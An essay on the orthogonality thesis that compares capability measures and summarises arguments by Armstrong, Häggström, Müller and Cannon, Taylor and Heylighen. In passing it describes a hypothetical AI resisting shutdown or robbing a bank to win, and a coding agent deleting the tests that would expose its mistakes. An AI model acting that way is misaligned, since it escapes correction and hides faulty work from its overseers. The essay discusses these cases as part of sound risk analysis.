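The hard case involves two identical retargetable agents, both copies of robot A. One has the easy goal of putting everything in its place, while the other has the impossible goal of having the sock in its drawer and on the floor at the same time. An agent can have such a goal even though nothing could satisfy it. Armstrong gives the example of an AI that wants to disprove a basic rule of classical logic within classical logic. It would soon realise that this means proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

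In the household where each object ends up in its place half the time anyway, a fully tidy room scores 3 bits for the copy whose goal is a tidy room. If any other result scores zero, that copy averages 0.729 × 3 = 2.19 bits. The copy with the impossible goal always scores zero, because all outcomes are equally bad for it, so every outcome is at least as good as the one it gets. The table adds robot B, and the last column shows what each machine would average if we gave it each of the eight arrangements as its goal in turn.

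| Machine | Its own goal | Score by its own goal | Average over the eight arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything in its place | 2.19 bits | 2.19 bits |
| A | Sock in two places at once | 0 bits | 2.19 bits |
| B | Everything in its place | 0.65 bits | 0.65 bits |

When each robot is scored on its own goal, the clumsy robot, B, ranks between two identical copies of the precise robot, A. If the two copies exchange goals, they also exchange scores, so the difference between them can't come from their machinery. When scores are averaged over the list of goals, the two copies get the same score and both rank above B. Every robot scores zero on the impossible goal, so adding it to the list would lower all three averages by the same proportion and leave the order unchanged.

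A goal can also be too easy. A third copy of A that wants the sun to rise always gets what it wants but also scores zero, because the sun would have risen anyway. If optimization power means how far an agent has moved the world in its preferred direction, the first copy does have more of it than the other two. But a measure that gives three identical machines scores of 2.19, 0 and 0 doesn't measure what Bostrom means by intelligence.

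### Goals that some agents can't have

The weaker form of the thesis is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form, which Yudkowsky gives on Arbital, adds that creating an agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of computing how to achieve it. This allows for impossible and very difficult goals. If a goal requires solving a problem that no feasible computer could solve, an agent with that goal will fail, but so would anyone we paid to solve the problem. The robot that wants the sock in two places fails for this sort of reason. Its failure is due to the task and doesn't imply that the robot is unintelligent.

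Some goals conflict with intelligence more directly, which is why Armstrong writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to be much less efficient might start at any level of intelligence, but it wouldn't stay there long, and it's hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. The same is true of an agent that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. A more technical example uses Gödel's result that any consistent system of reasoning capable of arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. An agent might want to prove the statement that a more intelligent version of itself couldn't prove. Each improvement changes which statement that is, so becoming smarter doesn't help the agent reach its goal.

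Armstrong also leaves out goals that are too complicated to use. An agent can't function intelligently if describing its goal takes five planets' worth of material, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks its goal. With these exceptions, he defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He considers only high intelligence because, he argues, we can always make an agent less capable. That works well for simple goals, but if we keep reducing the capability of an agent with a complex goal, it will eventually be unable to represent the goal, as Bostrom's remark about memory implies. So the graph also has an empty corner where very simple minds would have very complex goals.

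Two exceptions to the claim that intelligence and goals vary independently hold however we measure capability. One is an agent that wants to be stupid, because its goal is about its own intelligence. The other is a goal too large to fit in the agent's memory.

### What the thesis means under each measure

If we score agents by their own goals, the thesis becomes a separate claim for each goal: for every score possible with that goal, some agent with the goal could get it. This is still meaningful, and probably true with the usual exceptions, but scores are no longer comparable across goals. A robot that only wants the book in its place can score at most 1 bit, since the book ends up there half the time anyway, while one that wants all three objects in place can score up to 3 bits. So no robot in this household that only wants the book in its place can score 2 bits, however skilful it is.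 Dividing each score by its maximum doesn't fix this, because robot A then gets 90% for the book and 73% for all three objects with the same machinery. Under this measure, the critic's third premise is largely right.

Averaging over goals restores a common scale, but Legg and Hutter's measure underrates agents that don't want reward, so, read literally, it makes a high score incompatible with some goals. To avoid this, we have to score what an agent's machinery would achieve if it had each test goal as its own. The agent's actual goal then has no effect on its score, so the thesis holds almost as Bostrom stated it. The weights on the test goals still matter, as they did for the mail sorters, because changing them can change which machine ranks higher. But agents with the same machinery still get the same score, whatever they want, so the weights don't tie intelligence to any final goal.

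If agents can only be partially ordered by capability, some can't be ranked against each other, so we can't place them all on Bostrom's single axis of intelligence. We can still say that for any agent and any final goal, there could be another agent that has this goal and is at least as capable under every test goal. This version of the claim doesn't require weighting the test goals. It also covers the cases that people worry about most, because Armstrong defines a superhuman AI as one that exceeds the best human at all or almost all tasks, and an agent that is better at everything ranks above humans without any averaging. But we can no longer place specialists with different strengths at the same level and say that their levels are compatible with the same range of goals.

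### Does intelligence include questioning goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the orthogonality thesis for one kind of intelligence but think that arguments about the dangers of AI need another kind. In their reconstruction, the standard argument has two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

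"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" argues that both premises of the standard argument for existential risk from AI are true if read charitably, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control is about *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater in virtually every domain. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. The paper concludes that the argument is invalid because the meaning of "intelligence" changes between its premises.

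Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so if intelligence is general, an agent that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every domain should be able to do this too. They also ask why, if intelligence is only instrumental, programs that already play Go far better than people aren't dangerous. Such a program considers nothing beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They say it seems arbitrary to suppose that a program could realise these things but never that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

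Häggström's reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Häggström agrees that a superintelligent agent could think about its final goal, but expects it to change the goal only in special circumstances. Suppose an AI that wants to maximise paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for "better", and until it changes its goal, that standard is the number of paperclips. Keeping the goal will usually lead to more of them. The AI would change its goal, however, if a more powerful AI offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return and threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find otherwise, because changing would then lead to more paperclips.

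Häggström also denies that failing to reach moral conclusions has to be a failure of intelligence. Intelligence includes rejecting false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If an agent uses "better" to mean leading to more wins at Go, then the claim that keeping a promise is better is false when keeping it doesn't change the number of wins. This answer assumes that "better" has no meaning independent of the agent's goals. A moral realist would deny that, and Häggström leaves the question open.

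Häggström is less convincing about an AI that discovers that ecosystems matter more and changes its goal. He says this would show that its goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. If we redescribe every change of goal in this way, no agent can count as evidence that intelligence changes final goals. The thesis would then be true by definition, but the question is whether anyone could build an intelligent agent that goes on wanting paperclips. His point about the agent's standard for "better" is a good reason to think someone could, and it doesn't require redescribing the goal.

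The two sides disagree about which skills count as intelligence, not about the need for a preference ordering. We could add ethics to the test tasks if we had a standard for marking the answers, but an agent might get full marks and still make paperclips. Müller and Cannon discuss this possibility as moral insight without moral motivation, and say that it needs its own argument. Bostrom's partial answer is that even if anyone who fully understood morality would be motivated to act on it, an agent might reason perfectly about means and ends while lacking whatever full understanding requires. Such an agent wouldn't surpass people in every domain. But one that surpassed them in everything except ethics would be no easier to control, so the argument about danger doesn't require it to surpass them in ethics.

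*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) similarly distinguishes intelligence, which accepts a goal, from "wisdom", which questions whether anyone should pursue it. In one example, a coding agent told to clean up a software project deletes the tests that would have revealed its mistakes. Chang uses Bostrom's thesis as one reason for separating intelligence from wisdom, so his framework can't also be evidence for the thesis.

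### Whether minds can be built with the two apart

The argument from measurement is weak evidence about what kinds of minds anyone could build. We can give the tidying robots any of the eight goals, even though we can't score them without a target. Now suppose we could measure intelligence without specifying a goal, and found that every mind above a certain level wanted the same thing. The thesis that intelligence and goals vary independently would then be false, even though the measure needed no goal. To refute the thesis, someone therefore has to show that something about minds prevents some combinations of intelligence and goals.

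Armstrong considers two claims of this kind about the superintelligent AIs that people could design. According to *convergence*, they would all end up with one of a small set of goals, even if their designers wanted something else, knew about the convergence and did everything they could to prevent it. He finds this very unlikely, and quotes someone who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. *Incompleteness* is the weaker claim that large categories of goals would be out of reach. Armstrong finds this more plausible, since the process that produces a superintelligence might not be able to produce every kind of goal. Incompleteness would still be enough to contradict the thesis.

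Even if all combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, they may not be equally likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates Bostrom's claim about theoretical possibility from stronger claims about likelihood, and argues that moving from possibility to likelihood exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Tarsney uses a modest version of the thesis in his account of the argument for catastrophic risk: training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have particular final goals. He adds the premise that it is hard to give an AI the goals we want or to be confident that we have succeeded, and says it is unclear whether this is true.

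Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, interprets the strong form of the thesis in a way that connects possibility with likelihood. She takes it to imply that, approximately,

length of the agent's code = length of the code for its intelligence + length of the code for its goal + a constant

If the shortest program for some combination is 20 bits longer than this, and each extra bit halves a program's probability, the agent is still possible but about a million times less likely than the formula implies. Taylor rejects this strong form of the claim. She also rejects the opposite view, that goals converge as intelligence increases, because a paperclip maximiser seems coherent. She calls the relationship oblique, meaning that intelligence and values are neither independent nor the same thing.

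One of her reasons is that some values require certain abilities. Animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do, and animals below a certain brain complexity tend not to be social, so they are unlikely to have the values of social animals. A reader had objected that people often have goals they can't achieve, but after this explanation agreed that the ability to understand a goal differs from the ability to achieve it. Arbital's qualification is about the difficulty of achieving goals, so it doesn't obviously cover these cases.

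Taylor's other main reason is that learning changes the terms in which an agent thinks about the world. She compares this to having a wrong idea of how the rooms in a house are connected. Suppose a robot wants to be in the room between the kitchen and the hall, then discovers that there are two such rooms. Its old goal doesn't determine which one it should prefer. Relativity similarly changed some of the basic terms of Newton's physics, rather than only adding detail. An agent could translate its old terms into the new ones in the way that distorts its old picture least, but Taylor thinks choosing how to measure distortion is more like having a preference than applying a rule of rationality.

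Taylor's argument is a more serious challenge than the argument from measurement. Every measure of capability takes an outcome space as given, and if an agent's own outcome space changes as it learns, "the same goal at a higher level of intelligence" may have no exact meaning. Another reader replied that an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still have any coherent utility function stated in terms that closely match reality. That seems right, and it preserves most of Bostrom's claim about which highly intelligent agents are possible. Taylor's argument is a stronger objection to the idea that an agent can become more intelligent while its goal stays exactly the same.

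In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that intelligence needs values to work at all. Natural selection gave animals internal standards that rule out bad actions before they can kill the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Without such standards, an intelligence would face the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and consequences are relevant. Heylighen imagines someone choosing a product by 24 criteria, such as price, safety and beauty. Even if each criterion could only be met or not met, there would be 2²⁴ combinations, or about 16.8 million. He concludes that nothing physical could compute a realistic utility function for the whole world.

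He thinks large language models avoid the problem because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from text written by people, and these values help them focus on what is relevant. He therefore says the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models.

An agent needs some way to ignore most of what it could consider, but Heylighen's argument doesn't establish that this requires human values. An animal's sense of taste helps it survive and reproduce, and a sand-counting machine could have shortcuts that help it count sand. Chess programs already ignore most possible continuations without valuing anything except a good position. An agent that cares about only one thing also doesn't need a complete utility function for the world, although it still has to work out what affects that thing.

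Heylighen also writes that the goals of language models come from their users' prompts. This makes the models partly retargetable, since the same model can help one person argue for a proposal and another argue against it. The values it learned in training may still affect how it answers both people, and whether it answers at all. It is an empirical question whether developers could change those values too without making the model less capable. They could investigate it by training two copies of the same model to have opposing values and comparing how well they do on tasks that both are trying to complete.
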